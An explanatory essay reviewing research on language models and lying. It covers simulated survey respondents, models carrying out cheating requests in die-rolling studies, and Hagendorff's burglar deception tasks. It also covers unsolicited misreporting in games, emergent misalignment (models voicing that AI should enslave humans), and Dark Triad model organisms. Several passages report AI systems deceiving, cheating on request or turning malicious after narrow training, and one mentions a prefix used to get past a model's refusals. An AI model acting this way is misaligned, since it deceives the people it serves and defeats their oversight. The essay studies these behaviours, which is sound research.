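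Two further prompts gave the models a reason to look bad. One described a senior management job that involved making decisions that hurt employees, and the other described a defendant who might receive treatment instead of harsh punishment. Scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism usually rose with the first prompt, while the second had mixed effects. In a follow-up experiment, Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to appear ruthless to the employer or seriously impaired to the court. For the management job, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism then rose by more than 70 percentage points, so the models could already give such answers but needed a clear instruction to do so.

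The management prompt is really another case of trying to make a good impression, because an applicant who thinks the company wants a ruthless manager will try to look ruthless. The smaller changes in the court case may be sensible too, because a defendant pretending to be mentally impaired has little reason to seem more narcissistic. No human group took the same tests, so the experiment can't show whether people would respond the same way.

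These results are mainly about the models' own conduct, since the prompts didn't describe a particular person to imitate. But the answers are hard to call false. When Dana says she voted, her answer contradicts a fact, whereas a model has no established level of narcissism for its answer to misstate, and its "private" answers are just its answers to a different prompt. A model also can't be sentenced, so a prompt about a court case may have led it to play an imagined defendant. The study shows that models change their answers to suit a situation, but not that they hide an accurate opinion of themselves.

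GPT-4.1 refused to give 37 to 61 percent of the answers in some of the tests with explicit instructions, particularly the court case, perhaps because of its safety training. The answers it did give changed as much as almost any other model's.

### Flattering answers on someone else's behalf

A described person provides the missing standard of truth. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, created 50 personas with assigned levels of five personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers estimated persona i's score θᵢ under both instructions and calculated

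d = mean(Δᵢ) / SD(Δᵢ), where Δᵢ = θᵢ(good impression) − θᵢ(honest),

with the sign arranged so that a positive d always meant a more desirable profile.

When the personas rated one statement at a time, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The researchers then asked the personas which of two almost equally flattering statements described them better. One statement might be about kindness and the other about being well organised. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant in this format.

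The paired format makes it hard to flatter oneself, because when both options look equally good, someone who wants to impress has no reason to prefer either. Psychologists use paired questions with job applicants for this reason. Like human applicants, the models' personas flattered themselves when they could and largely stopped when the format prevented it, which doesn't mean the models became more honest.

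Okada and colleagues found that the shifts on the rating scale were about as large as those of people given similar instructions in earlier studies. The comparison is rough because those studies used different questionnaires and scoring methods. Also, d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, so simulated respondents who all flatter themselves by a similar amount can have a large d without flattering themselves more than people do. For example, if every persona's score rises by about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2. If people's scores also rise by 1 point on average but with a standard deviation of 2, d is only 0.5.

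Many people try to make a good impression in ordinary surveys, even though nobody tells them to. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether simulated respondents do the same. They gave three models the profiles of 5,441 imaginary Americans, including age, race, party and religious attendance, and asked questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. One question was whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance. They treated "more" as the socially desirable answer.

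They measured how much further the models leaned towards the desirable answer than real respondents did. When a question had unordered options, this gap was

D = share of simulated respondents choosing the desirable answer − share of real respondents choosing it.

For example, if 60 percent of people and 80 percent of simulated respondents chose it, D would be 0.20. For questions with a graded scale, D was the difference between the average answers divided by the scale's length. The mean gap across nine questions was 0.22 for a small Llama model, 0.12 for a larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

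Political leaning may explain part of this gap. On every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so a model that generally leaned left would produce a similar gap. The questions that divided left and right least are a better test, but their results conflict. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of 0.30 on a question about drug addiction and −0.05 on one about the roles of men and women.

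The models also responded differently from people when asked to be sincere. Survey interviewers often tell respondents that there are no right answers and ask them to answer sincerely, which reduces the pressure to give an acceptable answer. A similar message increased GPT-4.1-mini's average distance from the human answers by 0.065. If the model had been simulating a respondent who worried about being judged, the message should have reduced that distance. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning sincerity may have made the model more aware that it was being evaluated.

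GPT-4.1-mini and the small Llama model gave answers closer to the human ones when they were asked what "this respondent" would think instead of being asked the question directly. The larger Llama model did not improve. With the new wording, the model predicts another person's answer rather than speaking as that person, which may weaken the assistant's tendency to give acceptable answers.

All these comparisons measured the models against what real respondents told an interviewer. If some respondents had already adjusted their opinions to look good, the models' answers were even further from what people privately believed. A model that matched the survey more closely would then be better at predicting what people report, but not necessarily what they believe.

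### Reports without records

Survey answers about voting, unlike those about opinions, can be compared with official records. According to *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026), 91.6 percent of respondents in a survey about Estonia's 2023 election said they had voted or intended to vote, but turnout in the population the survey covered was 70.7 percent. *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* (2025) cites an analysis of 184 elections in 55 countries, in which surveys overstated turnout by almost 15 percent on average.

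Some of this gap comes from who takes part, because people who answer surveys are more likely to vote. Suppose that a share v of the respondents voted, that all of them said so, and that a share r of the non-voters falsely claimed to have voted. The share who say yes is then

p(yes) = v + (1 − v)r.

If the Estonian respondents voted at the national rate of 70.7 percent, about 71 percent of the non-voters gave a false answer or stated an intention that they didn't carry out. If 80 percent voted, that share falls to 58 percent. If 91.6 percent voted, it is zero and everyone told the truth.

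A model that learns only from the answers can't distinguish these cases. In each, its best prediction is "yes" with a probability of 0.916, and its average loss is 0.42 bits. Next-token prediction rewards the model for matching what people say, so it can learn to reproduce misreports at the right rate without representing them as false. In the toy models that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, tracking unreliable sources helped because the network could check their false statements against facts it had memorised. The training text seldom contains a fact about Dana's vote elsewhere.

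Some of the missing information appears elsewhere in the training text. Election offices publish turnout figures, political scientists write about respondents who misreport, and a few people admit online that they lied to a pollster. A model could learn from these sources that surveys overstate turnout and still not use that knowledge when it answers as Dana. Or it could overcorrect and have simulated respondents say they voted at the official turnout rate, which is lower than the rate real respondents report.

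Some groups also misreport more than others. *A small-area ecological approach* describes a comparison of answers with American voting records from 2001. Non-voters under the most pressure to vote, such as highly educated, partisan or religious people, were the most likely to say they had voted. Educated people also tend to vote more, so the survey answers exaggerate how much education affects turnout. A model that treated such answers as facts would learn and repeat this exaggeration.

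Most studies of simulated voters can't detect this problem because they compare the simulated votes with people's own reports or with totals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares how each group of simulated voters votes with how people in that group say they voted. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) also uses election results and polls. Election results record actual votes, but only as totals, where errors about individuals can cancel out. The same paper describes earlier work in which simulated respondents matched survey averages, but nearly half of the statistical relationships between their characteristics and their answers differed significantly from those in the human data.

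No published study appears to compare simulated respondents with validated voting records for the same individuals. Turnout would suit such a test better than party choice because officials record who voted but not whom they voted for. Researchers could give a model a real respondent's profile and ask whether she voted and what she told the interviewer. A model that could identify misreports, and not just state that surveys contain errors, would give different answers to the two questions for people who misreported.

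### People who know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used OpenAI's early models to simulate the participants in four classic experiments, varying only their names and titles. Some results were close to the human ones. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave the full series of electric shocks, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65%). The researchers also invented a new scenario of the same kind, since the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment.

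The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency for a group's median guess to be more accurate than most of its members' guesses. The researchers asked general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as how many bones an adult has. Human guesses vary widely, but most of the participants simulated by one of the more advanced models gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium (660 degrees Celsius). ChatGPT and GPT-4 were similarly accurate.

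Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice estimates how long it would take to reach the moon. Alice remembers that the moon is about 238,900 miles away, divides by 60 miles an hour and gets 166 days.

The earlier models in the study didn't have this problem, so the researchers suspected that training for truthfulness had caused it. Something like the information budget may also have contributed. The name "Ms. Olson" contains no information about what she knows of aluminium, so simulated people could have differed only by chance, and the model's answers were nearly certain. A prompt that describes someone's mistaken beliefs has a different effect, as the flat-earther and the medieval physician showed. Models could play people whose errors were obvious from the role, but the early models with this problem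 didn't add ordinary ignorance that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

Newer models are far more capable, so this experiment is mainly of historical interest. It still shows that better knowledge of the world can make a simulation worse, because a model that knows more about aluminium has to keep more knowledge out of Ms. Olson's answer.

### Cheating on request

Cheating experiments let researchers compare what participants report with a known fact, which surveys usually do not allow. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant could expect to earn about 35 cents, while one who always reported a six would earn 60.

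About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a simple computer program and had to tell it exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent did. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, the economist Agne Kajackaite suggests that nudging someone to lie may damage a person's self-image less than asking outright.

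In a later experiment with the die, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers gave these to other people and to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for full cheating, most people refused, although they earned more if they complied. A second experiment replaced the die with a tax on earnings, paid to the Red Cross. Across both experiments, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 95 percent with the die and about 60 percent with the tax.

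Adding a warning could reduce the models' compliance. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had a limited effect. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, particularly when it came at the end of the user's instructions.

Some of the requests tested whether a model could recognise an intention. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An agent has to recognise this as a hint before it can act on it. The models were less reliable with requests for partial cheating, and Rahwan told the magazine that they behaved more dishonestly than people when given such instructions.

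But none of these experiments asked a model to simulate a person who cheats. The models were acting as assistants, and Köbis and colleagues measured how often they did what someone had asked. To test simulation, an experimenter could describe a person who has rolled a two and would earn more by reporting a six, then ask the model what number she reports. Most people were honest in that position, so a model that always predicted a lie would be a poor simulator. A good simulator would also predict that most of the people who received instructions to cheat refused, even if the same model, as an assistant, carried out nearly every such request.

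## Whether a better model of minds predicts misreporting better

Recent models can follow what characters believe, at least in simple stories. But when asked whether a statement is a lie, models are right only about 55 percent of the time, and when they play someone faking an injury, they exaggerate more than real fakers do. A better understanding of other minds might fix both problems, but predicting a false answer takes more than knowing what someone believes.

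### An applicant with a dismissal to hide

Suppose a warehouse sacked a man named Tom four years ago for repeatedly arriving late. He is now filling in a job application form that has the question "Have you ever been dismissed from a job?" A model is given a description of Tom and has to predict whether he ticks yes or no.

The model has to infer what Tom believes. He probably remembers the dismissal, but if his manager also asked him for a letter of resignation, he may sincerely think that he resigned. A model that can't separate Tom's belief from the warehouse's records would then misclassify an honest "no" as a lie. If the description never mentions the warehouse, the model can't infer what happened there, however well it reasons about beliefs.

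The model also has to account for what Tom gains by denying it. Ticking "no" may get him an interview, but he could lose the job if the employer phones the warehouse. A model can fail here by leaving out the possible phone call, or by lacking information about how badly Tom needs the work.

Then it has to estimate how strongly people respond to such gains. One simple way to write this is

p(false "no") = 1 / (1 + e^−(kG − c)),

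where G is what Tom expects to gain on balance, k is how much such gains influence people, and c is their reluctance to lie. If G = 1, c = 2 and k = 1.6, about 40 percent of people in Tom's position lie. A model that gets everything else right but sets k at 5 predicts that 95 percent of them do.

Finally, the model's output has to reflect its estimate. If it estimates a 40 percent chance that Tom will lie and researchers record only its most likely answer, all 1,000 simulated Toms will admit to the dismissal, when about 400 should deny it. An assistant trained to be honest may also avoid writing the false answer, even when answering as Tom.

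If a model got each of these four things right 80 percent of the time, independently, it would get all four right 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Perfect knowledge of beliefs would raise that only to 51 percent. Real errors can cancel out, for example when a model overestimates people's greed but is reluctant to write lies. Still, better theory of mind helps most when the model's errors are about beliefs.

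### Burglars and double bluffs

The best-known evidence linking deception to an understanding of false beliefs comes from Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which tested ten models in July 2023. Hagendorff first tested whether the models understood false beliefs. In one task, someone asks you where an expensive item is, you point to the wrong room, and the model predicts where that person will look. In the deception version, the person is a burglar, you want to protect the item, and the model chooses which room you point to.

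GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98 percent of the time, while the much older GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive option about half the time across all the deception tasks. Models that understood false beliefs better also tended to deceive more, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 in the two kinds of simple task. Hagendorff urges caution because there were only ten models, so a correlation of 0.61 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The models also differed in size and training, so differences in general ability could explain both the better understanding of false beliefs and the higher rate of deception.

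In a harder version, a friend tells you that the burglar expects a trick, so you have to point to the right room to mislead him. GPT-4 was at least 95 percent accurate about where a forewarned person would look, but according to the published version, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), it chose the misleading action only 71 percent of the time, even when it reasoned in writing. As in Ackerman's game, working out what someone believes was not enough to act on it correctly.

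Hagendorff's tasks also leave out most of what makes Tom hard to predict. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompts state what each person knows and what the goal is, so the model doesn't have to infer a hidden mental state. In Tom's case, this would be like telling the model that he remembers the dismissal and wants to hide it. The tasks also measure what the model would do, not how many people would lie to a burglar. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on behavioural science, treats predicting a person's choice and making one's own choice as separate tasks.

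The last of Tom's four requirements, willingness to output the answer, did affect the results. ChatGPT tended to respond to the burglar tasks by saying it would not assist in illegal activities. Hagendorff got answers by telling it to start its response with "I would". Without that instruction, the deception test would have partly measured safety training.

Later work has not settled why GPT-4 did so much better than its predecessors. Keller and Eisenmann list larger models, memorised examples and newer training methods as possible causes. A newer model isn't necessarily better at theory of mind. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested a series of models with public parameters and found that their theory of mind had improved less than their reading comprehension.

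### Lies that nobody requested

A model might also work out that lying would help it. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this with 18 models and prompts that didn't ask for deception. The model chose option A or B and sent a message to another player, who then made a choice. In one game, Matching Pennies, the players' interests conflicted, so a false message could help the model win. In another, called Nihilism, every outcome was worth zero points.

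All 18 models misreported their own choice in at least one version of the experiment. Eleven did so more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, and eleven did so more often when the other player had not yet chosen and could still be misled. Only four misreported significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a cooperative game.

The highest rate of misreporting in Matching Pennies was about 50 percent. That is the best rate against a clever opponent, who could easily exploit someone who always lied, but random messages would also produce it. The lower rates in the other versions suggest that the messages were not simply random.

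Models with higher reasoning scores adjusted their misreporting more to what was at stake. The difference in misreporting between Matching Pennies and Nihilism correlated at 0.57 with scores on a test of causal reasoning, and at 0.53 with scores on logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Taylor and Bergen did not measure theory of mind, so these results link misreporting to reasoning in general. In Tom's case, the relevant skill is noticing that a "no" could get him an interview.

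A model that accounts for the gains from lying can predict people less accurately, since most participants in the die-rolling experiments reported honestly even though lying earned more money. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models overstate how strongly people respond to experimental conditions. In a comparison of 156 psychology and management studies, simulated participants reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, depending on the model. But they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Such a model might correctly predict that the threat of a reference check makes applicants more honest, but greatly overestimate how much.

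### What the description leaves out

A model may reason well about Tom and still fail because it knows too little about him. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined the role of such information by comparing individual people with simulations of them. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their opinion again. Six models then simulated each participant, using the same comments and a persona based on their demographics and personality.

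Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in predicting people's final opinions when they received the real starting opinions, but all six were biased when they had to guess the starting opinions from the personas. Removing the demographics and personality traits while keeping the real starting opinions made no consistent difference in the three models tested.

This is good evidence that missing information about beliefs limits simulations. But part of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because people often kept their original opinion, and a program that repeated it would have been right whenever they did. The models' average errors still ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points. Their simulated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings. Even with people's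 starting beliefs, the models predicted poorly how people would respond to an argument. A model given Tom's beliefs might likewise fail to predict how he responds to the chance of a job.

A longer description of a person might seem to solve this. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much it helps by dividing a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular response to this question + noise.

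If the question is about past dismissals, the average is what applicants usually say, and Tom's general tendency might be to present himself well on every form. His particular response includes his reason for hiding this dismissal. Noise is whatever would change in his answer if he filled in the form again next month.

Ahn and colleagues could estimate these parts because 2,058 people answered some survey questions twice, about four weeks apart. People's general tendencies accounted for 6 percent of the variation around the average answers, their particular responses to questions for 55 percent, and noise for 39 percent. A model with detailed personas recovered only about a tenth of the variation in particular responses. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58 percent.

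In a related set of studies, the researchers varied the persona given to GPT-4.1. With an empty persona, its predictions explained 0.1 percent of the variation around the average answers. This rose to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with a full record of earlier surveys. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) also found that details such as age, education and clinical diagnoses made almost no difference to predictions of individuals' choices in psychology experiments.

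Missing information may be only part of the problem. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, explained 9.0 percent of the variation from the same records, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. The comparison isn't quite fair because the regression also learned from other participants' answers to each question, but the records evidently contained information that GPT-4.1 did not use.

These results explain how a simulation can look accurate without predicting any individual's lies. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models' individual predictions. If most applicants tick "no", a model can predict most of their answers correctly without identifying which applicants are lying. Tom might answer every other question on the form truthfully, so his lie would mostly appear in his answer to this one.

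An earlier application would help predict Tom's answer, but it could contain the same lie. Ahn and colleagues' method would count a consistent lie as part of Tom's stable response, because it measures whether answers repeat, not whether they are true.

### Learning from people's choices

Developers could instead train a model on how people behave. Marcel Binz and colleagues released one such model, Centaur, in 2024. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training on Psych-101, a collection of choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in tests on new experiments. This suggests that a model can learn something general about human choices, which might include how strongly people respond to gains.

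Critics dispute how much of Centaur's success comes from understanding the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the task instructions, and Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all four tasks tested. It did so even when the researchers replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, which a model following instructions would have obeyed. When they removed everything except the list of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models in two of the four tasks.

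Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using some of the information in them. But *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a participant's earlier choices. Someone who has just pressed the same button five times may well press it again, and predicting this requires no theory of what the person wants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds that Centaur predicts people's next choices well but behaves differently from people when it generates a whole series of choices by itself.

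That shortcut would help little with Tom, who ticks the box only once. But in a die-rolling experiment, a model could use it to predict a participant's hundredth report from the first 99 without knowing why the participant cheats.

Training on survey answers has not reliably helped models predict individuals either. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on participants' earlier survey answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the predicted differences between people matched the real ones less well. The variation it explained through people's particular responses fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

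They also tested a model trained on 170 social science experiments, which explained 7.6 percent of the variation in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, a different model without this training, explained 1.8 percent in the new studies. Most of what the trained model learned apparently applied only to the experiments it had trained on, rather than to people in general.

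To learn about lying, a model would need false reports labelled as false, and neither Psych-101 nor the survey data seems to provide them. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues have since expanded it into Psych-201, with data from 208,021 participants, but their list of added experiments doesn't appear to include any in which people lie, cheat or feign. One experiment asks people to recognise phishing emails, but they are the targets of the deception.

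The surveys almost certainly contain misreports, since people misreport in most surveys, but the answers alone don't show which ones are misreports. Die-rolling experiments in which the researchers record the true rolls would be better training material, because the data include the true roll and the money at stake for each report.

### Whether post-training hides what a model has learned

Another possibility is that pretraining gives models a good idea of how people lie, and post-training keeps them from using it. Developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of honesty. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the effect of a common form of this training as

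p_assistant(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) · e^(r(answer)/τ),

where r is the answer's reward and τ controls how far the assistant can move away from the base model. Suppose a base model gives Tom's false "no" a probability of 40 percent. If the truthful answer earns 1 point more and τ is 0.5, the probability of the false answer falls to 8 percent. The model has not lost anything it knew about Tom. Developers don't normally reward assistants for making characters honest, however, so the real effect on role-play could be much smaller.

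Comparisons of base models with the assistants made from them give some support to this explanation. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting human choices in every model family they tested. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But in the Qwen family it has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models have kept improving. Assistants' tendency to give more uniform answers can't fully explain the result, because their single most likely answers also matched people's choices less often.

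Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one game, a seller who made money from every sale knew whether a product was good and sent the buyer a message about it, which could be a lie. Base models predicted better in 32 of the 36 comparisons for this game, but all the human participants were buyers, so it tests whether models can predict how people respond to a possible liar, not whether they can predict when someone will lie.

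Assistants did better when people made a single decision. They won 57 of 71 comparisons in one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won in the first round of the longer bargaining, negotiation and sales games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people follow theory more closely in isolated choices, but retaliate and hold grudges in repeated play. Tom's answer is a single decision, which might favour the assistant, but lying is the sort of behaviour that training for approval discourages. The experiments don't show which matters more.

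Other evidence suggests that the effect of post-training varies. Pohl and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at several stages of post-training and found no general trend in how accurately it simulated people's changes of opinion. In Taylor and Bergen's games, reminding the models that lying is morally wrong reduced misreporting in 8 of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting altogether, while Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often. Most of the models that played fakers reported more severe symptoms in that role than when they played patients, so reluctance to write false answers can't explain their errors.

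None of these comparisons separates honesty training from the rest of post-training, and none tests whether a model can predict lies that researchers have verified. A direct test would give a base model and its assistant the same die rolls, payments and instructions, and compare their predictions with what people reported. If the base model predicted the right share of lies and the assistant predicted too few, the assistant's error would come from post-training rather than from a poor model of minds.

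### Switching off the parts that track belief

All this evidence about theory of mind and lying is indirect, because it compares models that differ in many ways. A better experiment would take one model, disable the parts that distinguish what a person believes from what is true, and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting human lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes similar methods for finding the parts of a network involved in its own lies, such as switching off attention heads or copying activity between runs. No published study appears to have used such methods to study how models predict human lies.

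The stories would need some care. When Tom lies about the warehouse, his belief about the dismissal matches the facts, so disabling the parts that separate the two might change nothing. His belief about the employer is a better target. Suppose the employer has already phoned the warehouse and knows about the dismissal. In one story Tom overhears the call, and in the other he doesn't and assumes that nobody has checked. The facts and the job are the same, but Tom has more reason to lie if he thinks he can get away with it. The model's sensitivity to his belief would be

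E = p("no" | Tom is unaware of the call) − p("no" | Tom overheard it).

If E is well above zero in the intact model and close to zero after the researchers disable the belief-tracking parts, the model uses those parts to predict the lie. Removing random parts of the same size should have little effect. The damaged model should also still state what the job pays and continue ordinary text, since otherwise it might have lost a more general ability. If E doesn't change, the model might be relying on a backup copy of the same information.

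Even a large drop in E would show only what the model's prediction depends on. To test whether the prediction gets worse, researchers would need data from people in the same position. They could pay volunteers for reporting high scores on a private task, secretly record the real scores, and tell half of the volunteers about the recording before they report and the rest afterwards. They could then average −log p(reported score) separately over false and true reports, before and after disabling the parts. If the average rose much more for false reports than for true ones, tracking beliefs would be helping the model predict lies. If E fell sharply but the predictions were no worse, the model would have been tracking a belief that made little difference to whether people lied.

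## Whether models take on the human faults they have learned to describe

A model can predict that Tom will hide his dismissal and still report its own failures. But assistants sometimes lie to users, flatter them and cheat on tasks, as people do in the text the models were trained on. They may have learned these faults from that text. Or later training may reward the same behaviour independently, in which case the resemblance to people is partly a coincidence.

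### The author and the actress

In their account of persona selection, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can write many characters, as an author can, and that post-training selects the assistant from among them. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To write such a story, a pretrained model has to take into account what each of them knows and wants.

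The account also says what further training will do. If developers train a model to give reply y to prompt x, the assistant should become more like the sort of character who would say y. In the strictest version, training works like updating on evidence:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) · p(y | x, c),

where c is a type of character. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 999. If a malicious programmer would slip a security flaw into someone's code half of the time and a helpful one would do so 1 percent of the time, each such example multiplies the odds by 50. After three examples they are about 125 to 1 in favour of malice. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strict, because post-training also creates a few internal features that base models lack. They do draw practical advice from the general idea. An assistant that must keep its instructions secret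 should learn to say that it can't reveal them, not that it doesn't know them, because the second reply is what a liar would say.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against expecting models to resemble the people they predict in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, each as an individual. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't become drunk. If she did, her thinking would get sloppy, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and her predictions would suffer. Training for accurate prediction would therefore push her away from drunkenness. People can predict an angry friend by letting themselves feel a little angry because human brains are alike, but a network starts out nothing like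 a human brain and so can't use this shortcut.

This argument is about what happens inside a network that learns only to predict. It doesn't imply that the network will behave well. A sober actress playing a drunk could crash her car if she stayed in character while driving home, and a network could likewise cause harm by imitating a fault it doesn't have.

The two accounts agree that a network can write characters it doesn't resemble, but they differ over what governs an assistant's behavior. If the persona account is complete, someone who understands the assistant's character can predict what the system will do, and its faults will be familiar ones such as ambition or resentment. Yudkowsky and Soares think the human manner hides something unknown and not very human, so they expect the character to be a poor guide to the system's behavior in new situations. A model that turns villainous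 after narrow training is evidence that training selects characters from text, but it isn't evidence against the actress argument, because an actress can play a villain.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that if post-training selects an existing character, base models should already contain the ingredients. Several results fit this prediction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion worked as well on base models as on assistants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes an attempt to give a persona good values during pretraining. Before post-training, the model scored 52.1 percent on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3 percent, a difference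 that could be due to chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training had elicited the persona.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates any view that separates the character from the network. A user's message offers two tasks, a puzzle about dice if a coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent. The assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the assistant's. Marks and colleagues can't tell whether the network has acquired preferences or the character's traits affect everything the network writes. Either way, the change came with post-training, not with learning to predict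 text.

### From insecure code to malice

The best-known case of a narrow fault spreading is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote such code, while the retrained model did more than 80 percent of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of unrelated test questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model wrote that humans should be enslaved by AI, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

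The control experiments are more informative than the main result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version also taught the model to write flawed code, so the flaws alone can't have caused the malice. On the persona account, this is because a helpful teacher and a saboteur would both write a flawed program for a security class, so the example gives no evidence about which of them wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare this kind of training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

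In another study, researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This is direct evidence that the training drew on something the model had learned from stories and quotations.

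The persona account doesn't explain why the retrained GPT-4o still answered about four fifths of the unrelated questions acceptably. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the account also doesn't predict how coherent a new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking the retrained model to play a kind nurse. It should manage the part if training only switched its default character, but it should play every character worse if training damaged that ability.

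The fault may also not be a human one. Programmers who hide flaws in code don't usually want machines to enslave humanity, but villains in science fiction do. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the bad Terminator's goals instead. A model can learn from text how people write about wickedness without learning how wicked people behave. Models that exaggerated when told to fake an injury may likewise have copied written portrayals of faking rather than the way people actually fake.

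### Thirty-six questionnaire items

To find out whether a model's faults fit together as they do in people, researchers need human data for comparison. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) collected data on both people and models in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity) and psychopathy (a lack of feeling for others). The researchers first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and games about risk and deception.

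They then trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on standard personality questionnaires, answered to give the highest score for a trait. The Machiavellianism set had only 36 items, each answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They trained eight versions of each model, 56 in all, including some on the opposite answers. The table gives their average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, on a different questionnaire that shared no items with the training sets.

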